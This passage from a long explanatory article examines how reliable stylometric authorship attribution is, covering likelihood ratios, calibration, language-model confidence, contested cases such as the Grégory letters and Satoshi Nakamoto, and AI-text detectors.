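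posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe the case before the stylometric result, and the posterior odds describe it afterwards. Odds convert to a probability when divided by one plus the odds.

A method that correctly matches 95% of true authors and wrongly matches 1% of other people has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.01 = 95 for a match. If the company's fifty staff are equally likely to have written the complaint, the odds that A did are 1 to 49 before the test. A match multiplies them by 95, giving odds of 95 to 49, or a probability of about 66%.

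| Possible authors, all equally likely | Prior odds | Posterior odds after a match | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 95 to 1 | 99% |
| 50 | 1 to 49 | 1.94 to 1 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 0.095 to 1 | 9% |

Counting people makes the 9% easier to understand. If one person in a group of 1,000 is guilty, a search will produce about ten false matches and will probably match the guilty person too. Investigators will then have about eleven names and no way to tell from the matches alone which person is guilty.

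The 66% figure applies if the company tested only A. If it tested all fifty people and only A matched, the other forty-nine results also count against A and raise the probability to about 97%. That figure is correct only if the author is certain to be one of the fifty. If there was an even chance before testing that the author was an outsider such as Carla, the probability is 64%. Both calculations also assume that the method's errors are independent from person to person, but errors tend to be more common among people with an average writing style and people who share the author's background.

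The error rates in this example are also lower than most real ones. Ghatpande and colleagues tested their methods on pairs of Japanese blog posts, each about 1,000 characters long, by 2,287 authors. With the threshold set so that both error rates were equal, their best system misjudged about 9.3% of same-author pairs and 9.3% of different-author pairs. A match at that threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 10, which in an office of fifty would give A only a 17% probability of being the author. The posts came from one blogging site within a single year, so they lacked most of the genre and date mismatches found in real cases.

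The same reasoning applies to essays. Suppose a university runs 10,000 of them through a detector with the original error rates, catching 95% of dishonest essays and flagging 1% of honest ones.

| Share of essays that are dishonest | Dishonest essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 475 of 500 | 95 of 9,500 | 83% |
| 1% | 95 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 49% |

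The detector is the same in both rows, and only the base rate, meaning how common dishonesty was before anyone ran the test, has changed. A university can truthfully tell a student that the detector is "99% accurate on honest work" even if a flagged piece of work is as likely to be honest as dishonest.

Somebody has to supply the prior odds. Nini and colleagues assign the expert only the likelihood ratio, and Ghatpande and colleagues hold that an expert who directly asserts authorship in court oversteps the expert's role, because the judge or jury must weigh the rest of the evidence. In an office, the manager often does both the expert's job and the judge's without noticing. A manager who reads a ratio of 95 as near-certainty is assuming that A was as likely to be guilty as innocent before the test, and nothing in the texts supports that assumption.

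### The prosecutor's fallacy

The prosecutor's fallacy confuses the probability of the evidence if the person is innocent with the probability that the person is innocent. In the example above, someone making this mistake would reason that because only 1% of innocent people match and A matches, there is only a 1% chance that A is innocent. With 1,000 equally likely authors, that chance is actually about 91%. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *McDaniel v. Troy Brown, USSC No. 08-559, 1/11/10* (2010) quotes the US Supreme Court's description of the mistake in DNA cases, which is to treat the chance that a random person would match as the chance that the defendant was not the source of the sample.

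Changing the order of a few words can turn a correct statement of the ratio into the prosecutor's fallacy. "The evidence is 95 times more probable if A wrote the complaint than if another member of staff did" is correct. "It is 95 times more probable that A wrote the complaint than that another member of staff did" is the fallacy. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) describes this as a persistent problem in testimony and is addressed to examiners and lawyers who need wording that avoids it.

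The Council of the Inns of Court and Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Guide to Statistics and Probability for Advocates* (2019) also describes a defence fallacy, in which A's lawyer might argue that the match is worthless because ten other people would also match. But the match raised the probability that A was the author from 0.1% to 9%. It could matter a great deal when combined with independent evidence, such as a record that A was logged in when someone sent the complaint.

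### Calibration

A method is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Barlow and colleagues explain this with weather forecasts. If it rains on 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, the forecasts are well calibrated at that level. If it rains on only 60% of those days, the forecaster is overconfident. A calibrated likelihood ratio of 33 should occur 33 times as often among pairs of texts by the same author as among pairs by different authors.

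Raw scores rarely meet this standard, so analysts usually convert them with logistic regression. They collect pairs of texts whose authorship they know, some by the same author and some by different authors, and run the program on each pair. Logistic regression then finds the straight line that best relates the scores to the logarithm of the odds that a pair shares an author:

ln(LR) = α + βx

Here x is the raw score, α shifts it up or down, and β stretches or shrinks it. The calculation treats same-author and different-author pairs as equally common, so the prior odds are 1 and the fitted odds equal the likelihood ratio.

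Suppose that long emails give α = −6 and β = 10. A raw score of 0.95 then becomes −6 + 9.5 = 3.5, and the ratio is e to the power of 3.5, or about 33. A score of 0.6 sounds like mild support, but its ratio is exactly 1, which is not evidence for or against anyone. If short chat messages give α = −6 and β = 8, a score of 0.95 gives a ratio of only about 5. In the office of fifty, A's probability would be 40% for the emails and 9% for the chat messages, although the manager's screen would have shown a 95% match in both cases.

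The conversion depends on the pairs used to fit the line, which should resemble the texts in the case. Barlow and colleagues note that such pairs can be hard to find for something like a threatening letter. They propose two corrections that adjust one method's scores without fitting a line. The better one accounts for how many one-off features a text contains relative to its size, and it beat logistic regression in about 45% of their tests across fifteen collections of texts. It is promising, but a user would still need evidence that it works on texts like those in the case.

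A system that is well calibrated overall can still give misleading ratios in individual cases. The best system in the Japanese study was well calibrated, yet it gave one pair of posts by different people a ratio of about 65 in favour of a single author, and another pair by the same person a ratio of about 250 to 1 against a single author. One same-author pair received a ratio of about 10 to the power of 28, which Ghatpande and colleagues call implausibly large because it exceeds typical values for DNA. If a report on a two-page letter contains a figure like that, the most likely explanation is a fault in the method.

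### Combining evidence

Under Bayes' rule, you can multiply the likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence only if they are independent. The manager who noticed Polish phrasing counted one clue twice, because the program's score already reflected it. Two experts can make the same mistake if they combine their findings after relying on the same clue.

Suppose police compare anonymous handwritten letters with a suspect's known letters. A handwriting expert finds features that one in 20 possible authors share, and a linguist finds turns of phrase that one in 30 share. If the suspect always shows both, the likelihood ratios are 20 and 30, and multiplying them gives 600. If there are 600 possible authors, 30 have the handwriting and 20 have the phrasing. If the two were independent, about one person would have both. But if many of these people learned both the letter shapes and the phrases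 at the same school, 15 might have both. The combined ratio is then 600/15, or 40, so the handwriting evidence adds little to the linguist's ratio of 30.

The reports would also share any mistake about who wrote the known letters. If a secretary wrote the letters in the suspect's file, both experts have compared the anonymous letters with the wrong person's writing, and their agreement proves nothing about the suspect.

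The correct calculation multiplies the first ratio by the ratio for the second piece of evidence given the first. Few cases offer enough data to work that out directly. For several measurements of the same texts, Ghatpande and colleagues instead extended the logistic regression formula so that each score gets its own weight:

ln(LR) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

The weights are fitted on pairs of texts whose authorship is known, and they shrink when two scores carry the same information. The researchers combined up to seven systems this way, and three together did almost as well as the best combination of five. Adding function words to pairs of characters hardly helped, presumably because many Japanese function words are only one or two characters long and the program had already counted them. Multiplying all seven results would have produced a far larger number from much the same evidence.

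### When a language model states its own confidence

Chatbots can give a percentage if asked, even when nobody has calibrated it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked fifteen leading models how confident they were in their answers and graded them by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated guesser despite reasonable accuracy.

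*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, an October 2026 case study by the independent researcher Brianne Lee, tests this on judgements about a writer. A boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45 had answered an extra-credit question by hand in a community-college biology exam: "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The teenager's answer was formal and hedged, while the oldest writer joked about hockey tickets. Lee asked six language models to match each answer to an age and gender and to give their confidence. Guessing would give 33% accuracy.

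| Model | Matches that were right | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

DeepSeek assigned the teenager's answer to an adult in 90% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost matched its accuracy, but across the main versions of the test it was no more confident when right than when wrong, so its confidence scores didn't help in deciding which answers to trust. Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when right. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were more confident when wrong, so a reviewer who checked only their least confident answers would have checked the wrong ones.

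The supplied list of ages made the models' judgements look stronger than they were. When Lee removed the list and asked for an open estimate, the best model placed the teenager within three years of his true age, or gave a range that included it, only a third of the time. Three models never did. Claude Fable 5's accuracy in the matching test also fell from 94% to 69% when it was told that the answers came from a community-college biology final.

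After most sessions, Lee revealed the true ages and asked the model to explain its choices. DeepSeek's explanations were the most self-critical, with a form of the word "stereotype" appearing in 68 of 114. Yet it was the least accurate and most confident model when judging the answers without context. Each session started afresh, so the models could not learn from their explanations, and Lee did not test whether an explanation would improve a second attempt in the same conversation. But the result shows that a fluent account of an error is poor evidence of good judgement. An investigator who asks a chatbot why it named a suspect may get a thoughtful answer from a model that would make the same mistake in a new session.

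The case study used only three short English texts on one topic, chosen so that style and age conflicted. Its percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often models misjudge age in ordinary writing. The study also did not compare the models with human judges.

Judging age is also a different task from naming an author, which may draw on what a model has already learned about that author's writing. When Desai and colleagues asked models who wrote recent public texts, Claude Fable 5.2's stated confidence was a useful guide, although it was too low on average: it averaged 17%, while accuracy was 27%. Fable 5.2 was usually right when its stated confidence was 25% or more. At the same level, Gemini 4 Argon was right 53% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 7%. The age results therefore cannot support a general claim that confidence is meaningless when a model names someone. Both studies support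 checking each model on each task, because the same stated confidence can correspond to very different accuracy.

The age study may be a better guide to suspects whose writing the model has never seen, such as most people in the office. For them, the model has to rely on the kind of general impressions that led to its mistake about the teenager. Those impressions can do harm before anyone names a suspect. If a chatbot judges that someone in their twenties wrote the complaint, and the manager removes everyone over forty from the list of possible authors, the program will divide its 100% among the remaining people even if the author is 45.

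## What has happened when people were named on the evidence of their style?

Researchers can count a program's mistakes when they test it on texts whose authors they know, but in a real accusation the author isn't known in advance. Of the five cases below, one ended when the author confirmed the claim and another when the US government cleared the man named. In the other three, the people named deny the claim and the matter is unsettled, so those cases cannot show whether the method works.

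| Questioned texts | Person named | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a crime novel of 2013 | J.K. Rowling | She confirmed it |
| The anthrax letters of 2001 | Steven Hatfill | The US government cleared him in 2008 |
| Anonymous letters to a French family, 1983–84 | Jacqueline Jacob | She denies it, and no trial has tested the claim |
| Bitcoin's founding documents, from 2008 | Adam Back | He denies it, and the question is open |
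| Messages signed "Q", from 2017 | Paul Furber and Ron Watkins | Both deny it, and the question is open |

### J.K. Rowling and Robert Galbraith

*The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel by an unknown writer called Robert Galbraith, came out in spring 2013. That July an anonymous Twitter user said that Galbraith was J.K. Rowling, the Harry Potter author. The *Sunday Times* asked two academics, Peter Millican of Oxford and Patrick Juola of Duquesne University, about the claim.

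In *The Rowling Case*, Juola describes how he turned a verification problem with only one suspect into a choice among four people. He and the newspaper picked novels by three other British women who were writing crime fiction at the time, Ruth Rendell, P.D. James and Val McDermid. The sample of Rowling's writing was *The Casual Vacancy*, which she had published under her own name. Matching the authors for period, country, genre and gender stops a program from choosing Rowling merely because she is the only modern British woman on the list.

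Juola ran four tests, on word lengths, four-character sequences, word pairs and the 100 most common words. Each test ranked the four authors by closeness to the Galbraith novel, and he eliminated anyone who fell outside the top two on any test, which left only Rowling.

Juola then estimated how often this procedure goes wrong. If none of the four candidates wrote the book and the tests rank them at random, Rowling has an even chance of placing in the top two on each test. Her chance of doing so on all four tests is (1/2)⁴, or one in sixteen. If she did write it, Juola assumed that a test ranks the true author first 80% of the time and second in 80% of the remaining cases. She would miss the top two on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of tests, and her chance of placing in the top two on all four would be 0.96⁴, or about 85%.

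Dividing 85% by one in sixteen gives a likelihood ratio of nearly 14. If any of a thousand novelists could have written the book, that ratio would raise the probability that Rowling did from 0.1% to only about 1.3%. The anonymous tweet made her a more likely candidate before the stylistic evidence was considered. If the tweet had an even chance of being right, the same ratio would raise the probability to 93%.

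Even 14 is probably too high, because the calculation treats the four tests as independent. Juola acknowledges the problem and mentions a reviewer's objection that no two features of a text can be independent, because one mind produced them all. At the other extreme, if the four tests always gave the same verdict, they would count as one test and the ratio would be 0.96/0.5, or about 2.

The assumption of independence matters far more in another of Juola's examples, three short stories from 1827 that Edgar Allan Poe may have written under his brother's name. Collins ran fifteen analyses, and Poe ranked first in every one. Juola applies a looser rule, a place in the top two of seven authors, and puts the chance of passing all fifteen by luck at about seven in a billion. That figure holds only if the analyses are independent, which is hard to believe when all fifteen examine the same stories.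 Collins called the results only suggestive.

The *Sunday Times* used the tests as a lead and established the attribution by asking Rowling, who confirmed that she was Galbraith. One correct answer is weak evidence of how often the procedure is right, though Juola's choice of suitable comparison authors before the answer was known counts in its favour.

*The Cuckoo's Calling* is now used to demonstrate stylometric methods because its author is known. The free program stylo comes with word counts from the novel and 25 other books, and Burrows's Delta easily picks out Rowling in this collection. Orekhov (2024), in *Does Burrows' Delta Really Confirm That Rowling and Galbraith Are the Same Author?*, objects that the other authors make the task too easy. C.S. Lewis and J.R.R. Tolkien wrote fantasy and died decades before Rowling's first book appeared, and Harlan Coben is American. Orekhov does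 not make this objection to the authors Juola chose.

He repeated the comparison with six recent crime novels by Tana French, Graeme Macrae Burnet and Stuart Turton. The table gives some of the Delta distances from *The Cuckoo's Calling*, where a smaller number means a closer match.

| Book | Distance |
|---|---|
| Rowling, *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* (her closest) | 0.83 |
| Turton, *The Devil and the Dark Water* | 0.89 |
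| Rowling, *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* (her farthest) | 0.94 |
| Burnet, *The Disappearance of Adèle Bedeau* | 1.08 |
| French, *The Secret Place* | 1.22 |

Six of the seven Harry Potter novels were closer in style to the Galbraith novel than any other author's book was, but Turton's was closer than the seventh. Two novels by French were only 0.63 apart, closer to each other than the Galbraith novel was to Rowling's other books. Orekhov calls the case borderline.

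Orekhov also tried the impostors method. Rowling got the maximum score of 1, but Burnet got 0.69, which Orekhov considers suspiciously high, and Turton got 0. Against eight fantasy novels by other writers, no rival scored above 0.05. Orekhov attributes the difference to crime novels following a formula and so sharing much of their language. Both methods rank Rowling first but differ on who comes second. An investigator who had left her off the list might have wrongly accused Turton with one method and Burnet with the other.

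Juola used a version of his procedure in a case where an error could have had far worse consequences. A man seeking asylum in the United States, whom he calls Bilbo Baggins, said that he had written anonymous articles attacking his home government and feared arrest and possibly torture if he had to return. Juola compared them with signed articles by the man and five other columnists, using two tests that only the top-ranked author could pass. He estimated a one in 36 chance of accepting a false claim and a 36% chance of rejecting a true one. He thinks the second rate is probably too high to rely on. There was little research on how accurate such tests are in the language of the articles, so he describes the 80% accuracy behind these estimates as little more than a guess.

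### Donald Foster and the anthrax letters

Donald Foster, an English professor at Vassar College, became the best-known authorship expert in the United States by attributing a poem to William Shakespeare. *A Funeral Elegy*, printed in London in 1612 under the initials W.S., mourns a murdered Devon man, William Peter. Foster published a book about its authorship in 1989, and by the mid-1990s he was arguing that Shakespeare wrote the poem, partly because it shares rare words and grammatical habits with the plays. Several American editions of Shakespeare added it. In 2002 the French scholar Gilles Monsarrat argued that the playwright John Ford was a much better match, and Foster publicly withdrew his attribution.

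In between, in February 1996, Foster correctly named the journalist Joe Klein in *New York* magazine as the anonymous author of *Primary Colors*, a novel about a presidential campaign. Klein denied it for months, then admitted it that July after the *Washington Post* commissioned an examination of handwriting on a draft of the book. So a firm denial does not show that an attribution is wrong. But Foster had a whole novel to compare with a large body of Klein's published writing.

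In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators, and five people died. The letters carried two different messages, which together gave Foster only about forty words to analyse. In August 2002 the Attorney General, John Ashcroft, publicly called Steven Hatfill, a doctor who had worked at the army's biodefence laboratory, a "person of interest". Foster, whom the FBI had consulted, then wrote "The Message in the Anthrax" for the October 2003 issue of *Vanity Fair*. The article pointed to Hatfill. It drew on Hatfill's writings, including an unpublished novel about a biological attack, and on overlaps between his movements and the places where hoax letters were posted.

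Hatfill denied any involvement and sued Foster, Vassar and the publishers, who settled with him in 2007. In June 2008 the Justice Department settled his separate lawsuit against the government for a package worth about $5.8 million. In August it told his lawyer that investigators had concluded he was not involved. That same month, prosecutors announced that another scientist, Bruce Ivins, had sent the letters alone. Ivins had died in late July, before anyone charged him, so no court tested that conclusion.

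The official finding therefore means that the allegation against Hatfill was false. It is harder to say how much stylistic analysis was to blame, because the *Vanity Fair* article also drew on his travel, career and character, and he was already a public suspect when it appeared. Forty words cannot distinguish one English speaker from thousands of others, so most of the argument must have rested on the other evidence. Readers who knew Foster as the man who unmasked Klein could not easily have seen this.

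### The Grégory letters

On 16 October 1984 someone abducted Grégory Villemin, aged four, from the garden of his home in Lépanges-sur-Vologne, a village in eastern France. Searchers found his body that evening in the river Vologne, his hands and feet tied. The family had been receiving threatening letters and calls from an anonymous tormentor known as *le corbeau*, the crow, and Grégory's father soon received a letter claiming the murder as revenge. The Connexion reports that there were hundreds of poison-pen letters in the case.

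Handwriting evidence had pointed to two other people long before anyone used stylometry in the case. In the weeks after the murder, experts implicated Bernard Laroche, a cousin of Grégory's father, as did Laroche's young sister-in-law in a statement she later retracted. Laroche denied everything, and a judge released him in February 1985. The following month, handwriting experts identified Grégory's mother, Christine Villemin, as the likely author of the letters. On 29 March, Grégory's father shot Laroche dead (Marianne, 2024).

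A judge charged Christine Villemin with her son's murder and briefly jailed her. The Dijon appeal court cleared her in February 1993 for "absence of charges", wording that Chauvin (2026), in *Affaire Grégory*, describes as exceptional in French law and equivalent to a declaration of innocence. The accusations have continued, and in October 2026 Chauvin reported that Villemin was suing a former journalist for €100,000 over Facebook posts that called her both the crow and her son's killer.

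Experts named a third person, Jacqueline Jacob, Grégory's great-aunt by marriage. Magnum la Radio's *Affaire Grégory* reports that handwriting and stylometric analyses in 2017 identified her as the probable author of the letter claiming responsibility for the murder, and as the probable caller who confirmed the boy's death. That June a judge placed her and her husband Marcel under formal investigation for kidnapping and confinement followed by death. A court annulled that decision in 2018 because of a procedural defect, without deciding who had written the letters.

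If one person wrote the letters that all these experts examined, at least two of the three identifications are wrong. Investigators suspect more than one writer, so the identifications do not necessarily contradict each other. Still, this history gives little reason to trust handwriting comparison in this case. It also matters for the stylometry, because that newer analysis gained credibility by agreeing with the handwriting comparison.

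That newer analysis came from OrphAnalytics, a Swiss company. According to The Dial's *Can a Comma Solve a Crime?* (2024), this was the first time a major French criminal investigation had used stylometry. The company submitted a report in 2020, and the part the press obtained pointed to Jacob. A further report, on another anonymous letter, followed in 2023. According to Particle.news' *Grégory Case*, a court order cites stylometric studies from 2021 to 2023 that attribute several 1983 letters to Jacob and strongly support her authorship of the letter claiming responsibility for the murder.

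Claude-Alain Roten, who runs OrphAnalytics, told The Dial that his results were reliable and matched what investigators had already concluded by other means. Jacob's lawyers had dismissed the earlier stylometric work as a "pseudo expertise". An outsider can't judge between them without the full reports, but several features of the case make attribution hard for any method.

The first is length. The press has quoted about two dozen words from the letter claiming the murder. At about that length, the existing programs in the German tests did only modestly better than calling every pair a match. The 1983 letters add material only if the same person wrote them, which is part of what the experts have to show.

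The suspects also come from one extended family in one valley. They grew up with much the same local French, and some may have learned to write at the same schools. The evidence against Jacob therefore depends on how much better she fits the letters than her relatives and neighbours do, which a general sample of French writers would not show. A comparison that leaves out the real author is also likely to pick someone of similar background.

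Roten accepts that someone writing a poison-pen letter will probably try to hide their style, for example by seeming foreign or less educated, but argues that attempts at disguise only supply more information. They might, since people who misspell words on purpose may not think to change how they use commas. But the argument needs testing on disguised letters by known authors. Without such tests, an analyst can count similarities as evidence against the suspect and attribute differences to disguise, so nothing in the letters could clear her.

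Judges and prosecutors disagreed about how much the evidence was worth. Particle.news' *Dijon Court Orders Interrogation of Grégory Villemin's Great-Aunt* reports that in 2025 the appeal court overruled the prosecutors' assessment and ordered investigators to question Jacob. By then the file held handwriting and stylometric opinions and a relative's 2022 statement, and experts were reviewing the voice on the anonymous calls. On 24 October 2025 a judge placed Jacob, then 81, under formal investigation for criminal conspiracy connected with preparing the abduction and murder. This status indicates serious suspicion but is not a conviction. According to Particle.news, she denied at the hearing that she had ever written to or telephoned anybody.

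The Dijon prosecutor then sought a second stylometric opinion, which was ordered in January 2026. Before it was ready, the case against Jacob ended for a reason unrelated to the letters. On 15 July 2026 the appeal court held that, at the time of the events, the alleged conspiracy was a lesser offence with a three-year time limit, so prosecutors could no longer pursue it. Le Quotidien's *Affaire Grégory* (2026) reports that the prosecution had agreed with the defence on this point. Jacob's lawyer, Frédéric Berna, said that nothing of substance in the file linked her to the case.

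Grégory's parents decided not to appeal, to avoid prolonging the proceedings. Their lawyer is waiting for the stylometric and DNA results, because the time limit does not apply to kidnapping and murder, and the court could still open a new investigation of the Jacobs for those crimes. The prosecutor general, Philippe Astruc, expected the second stylometric opinion in the autumn and pointed to DNA traces from the scene that are still unidentified. According to Chauvin, expert work was still going on in mid-October.

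The Dijon appeal court has twice ended proceedings against Jacob without deciding whether she wrote any letter. None of the 2018 annulment, the 2025 investigation and the 2026 ruling established whether the attribution is correct. If the second opinion agrees with the first, its value will depend on whether the new experts knew the earlier answer and how they chose their comparison writers. If it disagrees, the court will have two conflicting expert opinions about a few short letters and no known answer to check them against.

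### Satoshi Nakamoto

Satoshi Nakamoto is the name on the 2008 paper that introduced the digital currency Bitcoin. Nobody has established who used the name. In 2014 *Newsweek* reported that he was an engineer called Dorian Satoshi Nakamoto, who denied it almost immediately. *Forbes* asked whether stylometry could check the claim, and John Noecker, who worked with Juola, compared Satoshi's writing with documents by Dorian Nakamoto and six other people proposed as Satoshi: Michael Clear, Hal Finney, Neal King, Vili Lehdonvirta, Shinichi Mochizuki and Nick Szabo.

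No method ranked Dorian Nakamoto above King, who was the best match of the seven. Juola concludes that Dorian is not a plausible author but draws no conclusion about King, because the comparison left out more than six billion people. He reasons the same way about the Rowling test. If Ruth Rendell had come first, that would have counted against Rowling, but it would not have shown that Rendell was the author, because she was on the list only to give the program an alternative.

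Ruling someone out as the author of a text can help an accused person. The Dial describes how Jan Svartvik, a Swedish linguist, re-examined the confession of Timothy Evans, whom Britain hanged in 1950 for a murder that a neighbour had committed. Svartvik found it unlikely that Evans, who was illiterate, was the source of the most damning parts of the statement, which the police had written down. But stylistic analysis can also wrongly rule out the real author. Orekhov cites his own research with Daniil Skorinkin, which found that results change significantly when an author creates a separate persona with its own voice instead of just adopting a pen name. Whoever wrote as Satoshi may have created such a persona.

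In April 2026 the *New York Times* argued that Satoshi was Adam Back, a British cryptographer. Back denies it. The Bitcoin paper cites Hashcash, a system that Back invented in the 1990s. He was not among the seven people in Noecker's comparison, so that test could not have identified him.

The newspaper had two pieces of stylistic evidence. First, the linguist Florian Cafiero, of the École nationale des chartes in Paris, compared Satoshi's writing with that of twelve candidates. Back came closest, but Cafiero called the result inconclusive, and a different method produced a different ranking. The second was a count of the hyphenation errors each candidate shared with Satoshi. Back shared 67, and the next person shared 38.

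A ranking of twelve people always puts someone first, and an analyst who tries several methods gives each of them several chances. If five independent methods ranked the twelve at random, each person would have a 35% chance of coming first at least once. Juola warns that researchers have published so many methods that someone could run dozens of analyses and report the one that supports a favoured answer. His protocol therefore names the suspect and fixes the number of tests in advance. Cafiero disclosed that the ranking changed, which lets readers discount it.

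The hyphenation count looks stronger, and anyone can check it by reading the texts. Cafiero himself told The Dial that statistical reliability is not enough, and that an expert should be able to explain why a text resembles a particular suspect's writing. A list of shared errors provides such an explanation, but the gap between 67 and 38 means little until we know how much of each person's writing survives and how common the errors are.

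An invented example shows why. Suppose Satoshi made a hundred distinct hyphenation errors, and any technical writer of the period made each of them about once in 500,000 words. A person who left 550,000 words online would then share about 67 of them by chance, while someone who left 240,000 words would share about 38. Neither would be Satoshi, but the person who wrote more would seem a much stronger match. A fair count would compare equal amounts of text by each candidate and include writers whom nobody suspects, to show how many of these errors were common among programmers. The count would be meaningful evidence if Back still stood out then, especially through errors that almost nobody else made.

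Shared subject matter also makes Satoshi harder to identify by style. People become candidates because they wrote about digital cash and cryptography before Bitcoin existed, so their vocabulary will overlap with Satoshi's whether or not any of them is Satoshi.

Unlike most authorship disputes, this one might be settled decisively, because someone who holds the private keys to the earliest bitcoins could sign a message with them and anyone could verify the signature. The lack of such a message proves nothing, since Satoshi may be dead, have lost the keys or want to stay anonymous. For now, Back denies the newspaper's claim that he is Satoshi, and the question is unresolved.

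### QAnon and the value of agreement

QAnon is a far-right American conspiracy theory that grew out of anonymous messages signed Q, posted from 2017. For a *New York Times* investigation published in 2022, two teams, OrphAnalytics and Cafiero with his colleague Jean-Baptiste Camps, analysed suspects' social media posts. According to The Dial, the teams worked separately and reached the same two names: Paul Furber, who develops software in South Africa, and Ron Watkins, an American who promotes conspiracy theories. Both men have denied writing as Q, and no court or confession has settled the question.

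When separate teams agree, their result is less likely to come from a programming mistake, a quirk of one method, or the selective reporting that Juola worries about. But agreement can't rule out errors that both teams share. If they worked from the same suspects and samples, they would share any gap in the suspect list and any post credited to the wrong person.

How strongly agreement between two teams suggests that the real author is on the list depends on how often they would agree if the author were missing. Suppose each team chooses among twelve people and picks the true author 90% of the time if that person is on the list. Two independent teams then agree on the right name 81% of the time. If the author is missing and each team chooses at random, they agree only one time in twelve. Agreement would then have a likelihood ratio of nearly 10 in favour of the author being on the list.

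But programs do not choose at random when the author is missing. If one person on the list writes more like the absent author than the others, and each team picks that person 70% of the time, the teams will agree about half the time. The ratio then falls to about 1.6, which is very weak evidence. The QAnon result lies somewhere between these extremes, depending on how completely the newspaper reporters' list covered the possible authors.

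The QAnon case cannot validate the Grégory reports, although OrphAnalytics worked on both. Two teams attributed the QAnon posts to the same people, but nobody has confirmed that the attribution is right.

Furber offered a different explanation for the resemblance, telling the *New York Times* that Q's messages had influenced him and other followers so deeply that they had begun to write like Q. This could be true of a devoted follower, and it would mislead both teams in the same way. An analyst could test the explanation by limiting Furber's known writings to texts from before Q's first message in October 2017, which Q could not have influenced, and checking whether they still match Q's.

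## How reliable are accusations that a student or author did not write a text?

Universities have long used text-matching software such as Turnitin to catch plagiarism. It compares an essay with web pages, publications and other students' work, then highlights the words they share. The percentage it reports can be misleading because quotations and references also count as matches. But a lecturer can open the matched source, compare the two passages and judge whether the student copied, and the student can read the same passages and dispute the judgement.

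If a student buys an essay or has a chatbot write it, there is no source text to compare it with. The accuser has to infer from the style that the student didn't write it, and an innocent student can't point to a passage that disproves the inference.

### Bought essays

Contract cheating is when a student pays someone else to do assessed work. The stylometric test for it, authorship verification, compares the submitted work with the student's earlier essays, and a marked difference in style raises suspicion.

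A student's earlier essays can be unreliable samples of their own writing. Students usually write them at home, so an earlier essay may also have been bought or written with a lot of help from a parent. The authorship of exam scripts is more certain, but a script handwritten in two hours differs from a researched essay in ways unrelated to cheating.

An honest student's style also changes for good reasons. A lab report and a reflective essay need different grammar. A tutor who tells a student to drop "I think", shorten sentences and hedge claims is asking for changes in features that authorship programs count. A proofreader or grammar checker alters punctuation. In the German tests by Kiefer and colleagues, much of the loss of accuracy came after the first year, and a degree lasts three or four. A program that flags departures from a student's old style will therefore tend to flag the students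 who have improved most.

Software needs to be more accurate than human markers. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith (2018), in *Can Markers Detect Contract Cheating?*, gave seven experienced markers the same 20 psychology assignments, six of which came from essay-selling websites. The markers caught the bought work 62% of the time and correctly accepted the real student work 96% of the time. They wrongly suspected real student work in about four of 98 judgements, which is too few to estimate a false positive rate precisely.

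Dawson, Sutherland-Smith and Ricksen tested an early version of a Turnitin product that compares an essay with the student's previous work. In *Can Software Improve Marker Accuracy at Detecting Contract Cheating?* (2020), 24 markers judged assignments in their own subjects, first unaided and then with the software's report. They detected 48% of the bought assignments unaided and 59% with the report, so they still missed about four in ten.

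Ison (2020), in *Detection of Online Contract Cheating Through Stylometry*, tested three freely available stylometry programs on simulated cases. The programs' average accuracy ranged from 33% to 88.9%, so a university that picked one without testing it could have chosen the least accurate.

The largest study, *Detecting Ghostwriters in High Schools* (Stavngaard, Sørensen and colleagues, 2019), trained a neural network on essays from a company whose software most Danish high schools use. The network was right 87.5% of the time on a test set in which half the cases were genuine. If the errors fell equally on both halves, it would wrongly flag one honest essay in eight, and a flag would have a likelihood ratio of only 7. A flag could justify talking to the student about the essay, but it is weak grounds for a penalty.

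### What AI-text detectors compute

A detector has no earlier work by the student to consult. Many early ones relied on perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one word at a time and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th word and N is the number of words. If four successive words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.02 it is about 18. Chatbots tend to choose probable words, so low perplexity counts as a sign of machine writing.

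People also write predictable prose, for example when they have a small vocabulary or are following a conventional form such as a methods section. Famous texts are predictable to the model too, because they appeared many times in its training data, which is why simple detectors have flagged the US Constitution as AI-generated.

Hans and colleagues (2024) tried to correct for this with Binoculars, a method that uses two language models. It divides the log of a text's perplexity by the log of a second figure, which measures how unlikely one model's predictions are under the other model. The second figure acts as a baseline for how predictable any text on that subject would be. In their tests, Binoculars caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts and wrongly flagged one human text in 10,000.

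Pangram, the detector behind several of the accusations below, is a trained classifier. Its founders, Emi and Spero, described the method in a 2024 technical report. They have a language model write a "mirror" of each human text, on the same topic and at a similar length, so that the classifier can't succeed by learning topics. They then run the classifier over a large body of human writing, make mirrors of the texts it wrongly flags as AI-written, and train it again. This is meant to reduce false positives, the error that matters most to an accused writer, but the result depends on which human writing the company searched.

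Turnitin's AI score is the share of an essay's ordinary prose that its classifier labels as machine-written. Like the percentages other detectors show, it is not the chance that the writer is guilty.

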